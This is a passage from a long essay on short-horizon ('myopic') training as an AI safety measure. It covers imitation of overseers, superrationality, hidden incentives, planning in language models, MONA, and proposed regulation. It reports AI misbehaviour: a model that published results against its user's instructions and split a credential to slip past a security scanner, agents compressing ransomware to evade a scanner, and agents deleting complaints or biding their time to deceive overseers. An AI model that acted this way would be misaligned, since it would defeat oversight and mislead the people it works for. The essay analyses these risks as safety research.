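AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way around Ngo's argument about manipulation. An agent could learn to imitate its overseer instead of seeking approval. The pharmacist writes down the order they would place, and the agent is scored only on how closely its order matches. The pharmacist thinks about the future when choosing an order but never judges what the agent's order will lead to, so the agent gains nothing by making its plan persuasive.

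A single person is too limited to be a good model for a very capable system. Hubinger therefore considered an imaginary overseer who can consult a huge number of copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. Nobody could run such an overseer directly, but an AI system might learn to predict the overseer's answers.

Ngo asked what in the training would make the agent care about imitation. One agent might aim to match the pharmacist's order, and work out the pharmacist's goals to help it do so. Another might adopt the goal of preventing shortages. Both place the same orders during training, so they get the same scores. They could behave differently if the pharmacist tried to switch them off, because only the second agent has a reason to keep running.

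A critic setting out the presumed views of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more broadly that any objective powerful enough to be useful may be non-myopic. An agent that accurately copies a far-sighted overseer also copies the far-sighted reasoning that makes deception possible, while one that copies the overseer badly probably loses the useful abilities too. On this view, imitation only hides the long-term planning inside whatever the agent imitates.

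Hubinger agreed that a competitive agent must understand long-term reasoning, and that by default it may well acquire long-term values. The claim is only that an agent could instead use long-term reasoning to produce an accurate imitation of its overseer while caring only about that imitation. Such an agent would not be deceptive unless the overseer was. Hubinger also said that a model that merely behaves like the overseer during training is not safe enough to rely on, so developers would need another way to establish what the model is aiming at. This defence therefore does not assume that myopic training produces myopic cognition, which developers would still have to achieve.

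### Short-sighted agents that cooperate across time

An agent that cares only about the present may still act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next round. A short-sighted agent should press it every time. Not pressing it resembles deception, because in both cases the agent gives up something now for a later gain.

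Suppose the agent knows that it reasons the same way in every round. If it presses the button now, it almost certainly pressed it last round, so its total for this round is 1 − 10 = −9. If it holds back, it presumably held back last round too, and its total is 0. Holding back looks 9 points better even though the agent counts only the current round. This reasoning, which assumes that agents who think alike will choose alike, is called *superrationality*. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would still press, because holding back now can't change what it did before.

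Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Imagine that pressing the button takes 10 points from every copy of the agent that acts after round 1,000, and that the agent doesn't know which round it is in. If it thinks there is a probability p that it is one of those later copies, pressing is worth

$$1-10p$$

It will hold back if p is more than 10%.

The essay also shows the effect of uncertainty in a game between two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob. Each chooses to cooperate or defect. The table lists Alice's points first, then Bob's.

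| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets more by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets −1 whatever she does. She therefore has no reason to cooperate, and neither does Bob. (In a standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector would be worse than defecting too. Changing that player's −1 to −2 would make this a standard one without affecting the argument.)

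Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps Alice's and Bob's actions, so each gets the points the other would have received. The swap changes nothing when their choices match. When only one defects, each has an equal chance of getting 2 or −1, which averages 0.5.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

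Alice now does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. She still cares only about her own points in this one round, but she can't tell which player's result she will get. By the same arithmetic, any chance of a swap above one-third is enough, so it needn't be as high as 50%.

An agent that can't tell whether it is still in training is in a similar position. It may behave well in case it is, because it gives up little by pretending and would gain a lot from being released.

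The essay suggests designing agents that always defect against their own copies, refuse such bargains and never doubt where they are. An agent that considers only what its choices cause meets most of these requirements. But it would often do worse than agents that cooperate, so it would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. These thought experiments are about ideal reasoners and can't show how likely a trained system is to reason this way.

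### Hidden incentives

A much simpler program can make the same sacrifice without reasoning about copies. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that can influence their own future inputs. A news service that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. A program trained only on its current accuracy should have no incentive to change its audience, since the benefit comes later.

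One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous choice. The table shows its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers an agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers trained the agents with γ = 0, so the agents should have learned to defect.

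Agents trained with a basic method almost never cooperated. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate tended to be earning more when replacements occurred, so the method copied them more often.

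Choosing agents by their long-term results can restore the long horizon that their training left out. Suppose a hospital trains ten pharmacy agents on immediate approval and, after a year, keeps the one with the fewest recorded shortages. If one of them has found by chance a way to hide shortages, the hospital will probably keep that one.

Cooperation sometimes appeared even without this selection. The researchers also set γ = 0 in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

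The cause was a misleading pattern in the agent's experience. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. If a share r of its experience with each action came after the same action, the average rewards would be

$$\text{defect: } 0.5-r \qquad\qquad \text{cooperate: } r-1$$

Cooperation looks better once r is above 0.75. This agent stored only one estimate for each of its two actions, so it could hardly have had a long-term aim. A system that gives up reward now and gains later doesn't necessarily care about the future.

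In the other test, programs had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. If a program guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero in the next round, which made it easy to predict. Basic training again produced programs that ignored this opportunity, while population-based training often produced programs that used it.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, a remedy that moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to whichever agent comes next. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

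It didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where people became more interested in topics they were shown and came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the service more accurate, but it also changed the audience faster and altered people's interests more. This extra change appeared only in programs with an accuracy above 60%, so a developer who tested only programs below that level could miss it.

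### Look-ahead inside language models

Language models first learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Even this requires some foresight. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic gives an example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. To answer "An astronomer" when asked what to call a person who studies the stars, a model has to choose "An" instead of "A" based on a word it hasn't written yet.

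The training is also less myopic than it appears. A model reuses some of the results of its calculations at each token when it processes later ones, so training adjusts the early calculations to improve later predictions as well as the current one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether models prepare information specifically for later use (*pre-caching*) or whether information useful for the current token happens to be useful later too (*breadcrumbs*).

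To test whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted system, researchers used "myopic" training, which blocks the effect of later errors on earlier calculations. In their first, artificial task, the model received a series of numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. It could do this well only by working out the function for each number in advance. Ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Models with myopic training had errors of about 1 or more, not much better than the 1.26 they would have got by always answering zero.

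On ordinary text, blocking only slightly raised the average prediction error of GPT-2, a small model, from 3.28 to 3.40. The error was 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. Most of what GPT-2 carried forward was therefore breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

#### Planned rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, planned over a whole line of poetry. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They gave the model a line ending with "grab it" and had it write a rhyming one. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of the new line.

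The researchers then changed these features to test whether they affected the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they activated the feature for an unrelated word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It usually changed the rest of the line to suit the new ending. In a test on one poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, where the model seemed to plan the line.

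The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their tools may have missed them in others. They say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Such interventions are necessary because being able to predict a model's later output doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could predict its later output from its internal activity, but the model wouldn't be planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a model's activity and information that the model uses.

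Hanna and Ameisen require two kinds of evidence of planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model had to write "an" because the next word would be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely.

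These models planned much less in poetry. When the researchers activated features for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to it in up to about 40% of cases. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The models chose a rhyme early but didn't build the line towards it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more planning, with evidence of both kinds across 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its experiments altered the models' average internal activity instead of individual features, which may explain part of the difference. Models have become far more capable since Claude 3.5 Haiku, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 tests, so current models probably plan further ahead than the ones in these studies.

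### Evidence for long-term aims

A rhyme planned ten words ahead is strong evidence of look-ahead, but the model may still have no aim beyond predicting the next token. Poets write their lines to reach a rhyme, so a model that aims only to predict each word correctly has to work out where the line is going, just as the chess program has to calculate ahead to find a good move. The plan also ends with the line, whereas a persistent aim would have to last across many separate tasks and influence what the system does in each.

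AI safety researchers have debated a test that could distinguish whether a model can plan ahead from whether it cares about later outcomes. A developer asks the model to choose A or B at random, where B stands for an offensive sentence. In some cases, the model also has to write out the sentence it chose. If it avoids B more often in those cases, it may be choosing less randomly now to avoid writing the offensive sentence later. But a model that imitates a polite assistant would also avoid B, so the result wouldn't show which explanation is right.

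Later stages of training may encourage more planning than next-token prediction does. When a model learns from existing text, a badly chosen word doesn't affect later predictions, because each one starts from the correct text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output increases the pressure to plan, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes. MONA would limit this pressure to what the overseer's approval rewards, but a model may already have long-term aims from another stage, for example if its developers trained it to have a particular character.

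Planning a rhyme is not enough evidence that short-horizon training itself produces long-term aims. To test this, researchers could train a pharmacy agent only on immediate approval and then offer it orders that score worse today but make later orders easier to score well on. If the agent chose these orders for many drugs and in unfamiliar situations, they would still have to rule out the accidental pattern that misled the Q-learning agent. They could then look for an internal representation of the later benefit and suppress it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", to see whether the agent stopped choosing those orders. They would also need to run the same tests before the short-horizon training, because an agent built on a language model may have already picked up long-term aims from human writing.

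## What short horizons cost, and who would bear it

An agent trained one step at a time will miss some good long plans, whether or not it stays short-sighted. The sixth premise is that people can bear this loss. The loss includes good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. Developers also have to pay for judging every step, and the value of some tasks becomes clear only when they are finished.

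The drawbacks depend on which horizon designers shorten. Reviewing a capable agent more often mainly takes up people's time, while a short optimisation horizon can prevent an agent from becoming capable.

### Good moves that look like mistakes

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who understood only after the game how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues use this move as an example of what MONA gives up. They think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, and perhaps couldn't, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value.

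Suppose a Go master scores a conventional move 7 out of 10 and Move 37 only 3. A program that learns from these scores will play the conventional move. Ordinary training doesn't use the scores, and it reinforces Move 37 because the program wins more often after playing it.

The program might recover some of these moves by explaining them. Farquhar and colleagues let a MONA agent argue for an action before the overseer scores it, though they warn that this can make single-step hacks more likely. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that people can often understand ideas they could never have discovered, as physics students do with quantum mechanics. But they note that the only explanation for a chess sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and replies, which no overseer could read.

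In Go, the designers want the system to win, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. In most other work, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the scoring. MONA rules out many strategies of both kinds. It will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, but that gap can overstate the loss in actual performance. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

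Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, except where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They judged in 2025 that these systems could do only limited harm, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained to make money, which discovers that it can email ransomware. A simple scanner would probably catch the malicious code. But if developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner flags it, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent has no reason to compress the code unless the overseer thinks compression is useful.

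Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that a simple limit on the training horizon might produce agents that can't plan for the long term and so can't do many of the jobs people want done. It proposes overseer approval as a remedy. The paper gives a worse assessment of *quantilisers*, agents that choose at random from their best few per cent of actions, because they plan less well at every horizon, while short-horizon training leaves performance on short tasks intact.

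### The work of judging every step

Suppose developers train the pharmacy agent on 100,000 simulated weeks, with 50 actions in each. If they score only each week's result, a program can calculate the 100,000 scores from the simulated shortages and waste. Scoring every action requires 5 million judgments, which would take a pharmacist about 41,700 hours at 30 seconds each, or roughly 21 years of full-time work.

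Developers could ask the pharmacist to score a whole day's actions at once, which would reduce the number of judgments to 700,000. But each judgment would take longer, and the agent could more easily complete a hack within one step.

Google DeepMind's researchers expect that it will be too expensive for people to oversee every action of very powerful systems, even if they can reliably judge any single action. They propose giving most of the work to cheaper AI judges that ask for help when unsure. These judges will usually be less capable than the systems they oversee, and may be less accurate than an expensive human review. A judge might even deliberately ignore bad behaviour, which developers can test for by planting examples and checking whether the judge reports them.

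AI can also reduce the work of human judgment. If one system writes a contract of several thousand pages, a second can look for flaws and show a lawyer the few lines that matter, so that the lawyer only has to decide whether those lines are wrong.

These methods save some labour but risk poor judgments. Heath's learned overseer prevented hacking but taught the agent little. Heath concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build learned overseers that have enough foresight to be useful but don't allow the hacks to return.

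After training, much of the burden of frequent checks falls on users. They often check an agent's work now because agents make mistakes. As agents become more reliable, users will find fewer errors and may prefer to let the agents work alone. If frequent checks were still required, the pharmacist would spend an hour a day approving orders that are nearly always correct, to guard against a danger that may never appear.

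### Tasks that are hard to judge before they end

A task can have effects for decades and still be easy to judge early. Barak and Edelman give the example of a bridge, whose strength engineers can test before building it. They contrast this with a strategy for a company or a country, which nobody can assess confidently until someone has tried it.

Scientific research often falls between the two. A reader of their essay objected that scientists also depend on long programmes of work, citing the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined an approach, but it wasn't obvious that it would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. An overseer scoring Hamilton's work step by step would have had to guess for years whether it would work.

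Engineers have a similar problem when they judge software by reading it. One critic of the essay pointed out that an employer who runs an engineer's code learns a great deal that an inspection can miss, especially if the engineer is more skilled than the inspector. MONA lets a test result reinforce the step in which the agent wrote the code. But if a design decision made in January keeps the program fast in June, the agent gets credit only for what the overseer predicted in January.

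### What a long-running model achieved in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that, for points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

The same model improved results in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the small model. Six later record entries cited its work, as the record fell from 3,030 steps to 2,890. The model had published this result against its user's instructions.

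These achievements suggest that a strict limit on working time could prevent a lot of useful work. OpenAI's account doesn't compare long runs with short ones, so we can't tell how much of the success depended on length. But the company evidently expects long runs to be worthwhile, since it kept using the model for long tasks even after having to pause access to it. METR's measurements also suggest that agents can now do much valuable software work if they can keep working for long enough.

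As with Move 37, other people could check both results. Mathematicians can examine a disproof, and anyone can count training steps. Long-horizon training offers large benefits in work like this, and the score is relatively hard to fake. Developers could therefore use long-horizon training for mathematics and keep MONA for tasks with less reliable scores.

That division works only if habits learned on one kind of task don't affect the others. OpenAI's model was just as persistent in trying to get around security restrictions. When a scanner blocked one of its attempts for containing an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Training a model to persist at proofs may also make it more persistent in everything else it does.

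### Whether long-range strategy is worth much

Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose little by leaving long-range strategy to humans. They expect greater intelligence to help a planner less as its goals move further into the future, because even the best forecasts stop being useful beyond some point.

Barak and Edelman ask readers to imagine two companies. In one, a human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. In the other, AI makes every decision, including those about long-term strategy. They expect the second company to have little or no advantage, because an AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share and explain why. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found strategies that people couldn't understand, and the board would have to trust those strategies blindly.

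As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above average, and mayors 0.6, although the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that the ability to process information matters less in jobs with longer horizons.

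This is weak evidence. Companies also choose executives for their experience and other skills, so the best executives needn't have the highest test scores. The critic who defended running an engineer's code added that high pay and above-average scores could just as well be evidence that ability matters a great deal in the job. We can also learn little from differences between people about a system much more capable than any of them.

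The forecasting evidence only partly supports the argument, because forecasts were skillful weeks ahead for the weather but decades ahead for nuclear weapons. Planners can also compensate for poor forecasts by reacting to events.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train agents for long tasks. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches the end of a 100-step task about 37% of the time:

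$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step would complete a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would rarely receive a reward to learn from. This argument dates from when GPT-3 was a leading model, and OpenAI's long-running model shows that the obstacle is less severe in practice. These odds don't apply to an agent that can notice a dead end and turn back.

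Barak and Edelman use "short-term" broadly, which narrows the disagreement over what short horizons would sacrifice. They count winning a chess game or writing a program to a specification as short-term goals, since others can judge the result on its merits. By that standard, disproving a conjecture is also a short-term goal, even if it takes a model days. Their argument supports keeping AI away from a hospital's ten-year strategy, but it doesn't show that little would be lost if the hospital restricted its agents to one hour of work or if developers trained them one step at a time.

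#### Dependence on short-horizon systems

The critic agreed that AI's greatest advantage will probably be in short, well-defined tasks, but thought this advantage alone would make people dependent on AI. If AI systems are far better than people at writing software and finding security flaws, people will need AI to detect and contain other AI systems that misbehave. The systems used for this may have the same faults as the ones they monitor.

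Competition could also gradually lengthen the horizon. Suppose a company rewards its coding agents based on what users report in the first hour, and some agents learn to delete complaints. The company discovers this a month later and trains its agents not to do it. The agents may learn to leave complaints alone, or to delete them only when nobody will find out later. In the second case, the company has trained its agents to take into account what happens a month from now.

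Selection can do the same. Suppose 95% of the agents care only about the next hour and delete complaints whenever they can, while 5% have long-term aims and behave well until they have a better opportunity. A company that removes every agent it catches will keep mostly the dangerous 5%. To preserve the short horizon, the company would have to avoid training on some late-arriving evidence, which often reveals its worst mistakes.

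### Whether short-horizon systems can do enough

Carlsmith expects demand for far-sighted agents, and he adds in *Scheming AIs* that even ordinary safety training pushes models to be far-sighted. For example, a developer wants a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb whether the bomb will explode tomorrow or in ten years.

Carlsmith nonetheless thinks short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. They could look for bugs in code, run short experiments, test security and write papers that people evaluate soon afterwards. People could consider the long-term effects themselves.

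He considers the objection that some essential tasks may be both long and beyond human ability. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued that somebody may have to take drastic action to stop others from building a disastrous AI. On this view, only a very powerful system that plans for the long term could take that action, and people have most reason to fear that kind of system.

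Carlsmith replies with an example. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and have no idea how. An AI system suggests one step at a time, and aims only for a high score from you on each suggestion. If you can recognise a good step when you see one, the system earns its score by suggesting steps that lead to the billion. You get a plan you couldn't have made, from a system that has no goal for what happens by the end of the year.

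This is the idea behind MONA, so it depends just as heavily on the judge. A good-looking step can easily disappoint, as happened when the reviewers overrated AI research ideas. Carlsmith argues that such a mistake would be less dangerous. A system that aims only for immediate approval may propose an attractive plan that fails, but it has no incentive to propose one that helps it take power.

He acknowledges several remaining problems. The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may be unable to make a system short-sighted, and somebody could easily turn a powerful short-sighted system into one that pursues long-term goals. Training long-horizon systems directly may work better, in which case people may do it whatever the risk.

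In its paper, Google DeepMind is more optimistic about a related limit, *bounded autonomy*, which gives a system well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources. It argues that this limit sacrifices relatively little, because curing diseases and addressing climate change require great expertise but rarely full autonomy. This is compatible with the paper's warning about short training horizons, because a system with little autonomy can still plan far ahead. For example, it could design a five-year drug trial that people then carry out.

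### If only one developer limits horizons

A developer that limits its systems to short planning horizons pays for doing so, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the limit costs the developer $10 million a year in lost sales and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $100 million a year. If the developer would pay only 5% of the damage from an accident, its own share of that benefit is $5 million a year, so the limit leaves it $5 million a year worse off.

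Customers can also move to a rival, so the careful developer may lose most of its business without making the world much safer. If 80% of the work goes to another company's equally dangerous unlimited agents, the chance of an accident falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and the expected benefit to everyone shrinks to $20 million.

If Barak and Edelman are right, these losses would be small, because a company that used only short-term AI would remain competitive. Participants in the debate over their essay disagreed about who is harmed when AI misbehaves. One compared a badly behaved AI system to a dishonest employee, whose employer has strong reason to act. Another compared it to fossil fuels, which mostly harm people other than those who burn them. That participant also expected companies to choose cheap fixes that stop the visible failures without removing the cause.

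Both comparisons apply to the pharmacy. It pays for the medicine that its agent wastes, so it will look for a better agent. If the agent hides shortages, patients suffer most of the harm, and the pharmacy's records look better than before.

### Proposals for legal limits

A law could require all developers in a country to accept the same restrictions, so that careful ones wouldn't lose customers to domestic rivals. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed one of the strictest versions in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They wanted governments to bar developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, to control the resources needed to build them, and to make reporting mandatory.

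The Center for AI Policy discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent with Michael Cohen in a 2024 interview. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, which it ranks by how well it predicts they will serve a given goal over a long time. Cohen said that some such agents could be wonderful, but that nobody knows how to make sure of it.

The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, a developer would have to give it a real opportunity to escape, which could be disastrous, or a fake one, which a capable agent might recognise. Cohen warned that such tricks could work for years and then fail on the first agent that saw through them. According to *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press release about the proposal, the group didn't believe any system was yet dangerous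 enough to threaten human survival, and found it very hard to predict when one would be.

Cohen has also designed an agent that would avoid the problem. It works with one person inside a sealed room and optimizes only for its reward during the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that reward. Cohen conceded that it would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. For example, a pharmacy agent would be safer but slower if it couldn't send an order until the person left the room.

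#### Objections to the ban

The definition doesn't say how long "a long time" is. It also depends on what an agent was designed to do, but some language models have learned to plan ahead without anyone designing them to. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people. In 2024, he described chatbots as mostly imitators, with some weak reinforcement learning. Developers have since trained models specifically for long tasks, so this exemption would probably cover fewer of the leading systems today.

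Regulators also need to know which agents are capable enough to ban. Cohen suggested using a list of dangerous abilities and an estimate of the computing power needed to train an agent that has them. He called computing power a crude measure and accepted that the law would stop some harmless systems. Developers and users would lose those systems until researchers could draw a more accurate boundary. A national ban would leave foreign developers free to continue, so Cohen proposed treaties and restrictions on exporting the hardware.

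Osogami (2025) objects in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that training compute is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation after training, when the agent searches through possible actions. A limit on that computation would be hard to enforce, because agents can store results, share them or divide the work.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, once people know that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, they may allow T actions. Regulators could apply this rule without understanding the agent's goals or observing everything around it.

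It is difficult to establish that the risk is very low. To be 95% confident that serious incidents occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without an incident. If they raised the limit from 100 actions to 1,000 one action at a time, repeating the test at each step, they would need about 27 million runs. Even then, they might miss an agent that was waiting for the right moment. Osogami acknowledges this possibility, giving the example of an agent that behaves well until a fixed date.

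Other proposals treat the horizon as one restriction among several. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests maximum levels of "agency", similar to emission standards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists short-horizon planning alongside narrower knowledge, fewer permitted actions and supervision by another AI. With several restrictions, regulators wouldn't have to make any one of them so strict that the agent became useless.

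The usual legal approach is different. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and imposes duties such as providing technical documentation. That threshold treats two models trained with the same computing power alike, even if one answers single questions and the other works alone for a week.
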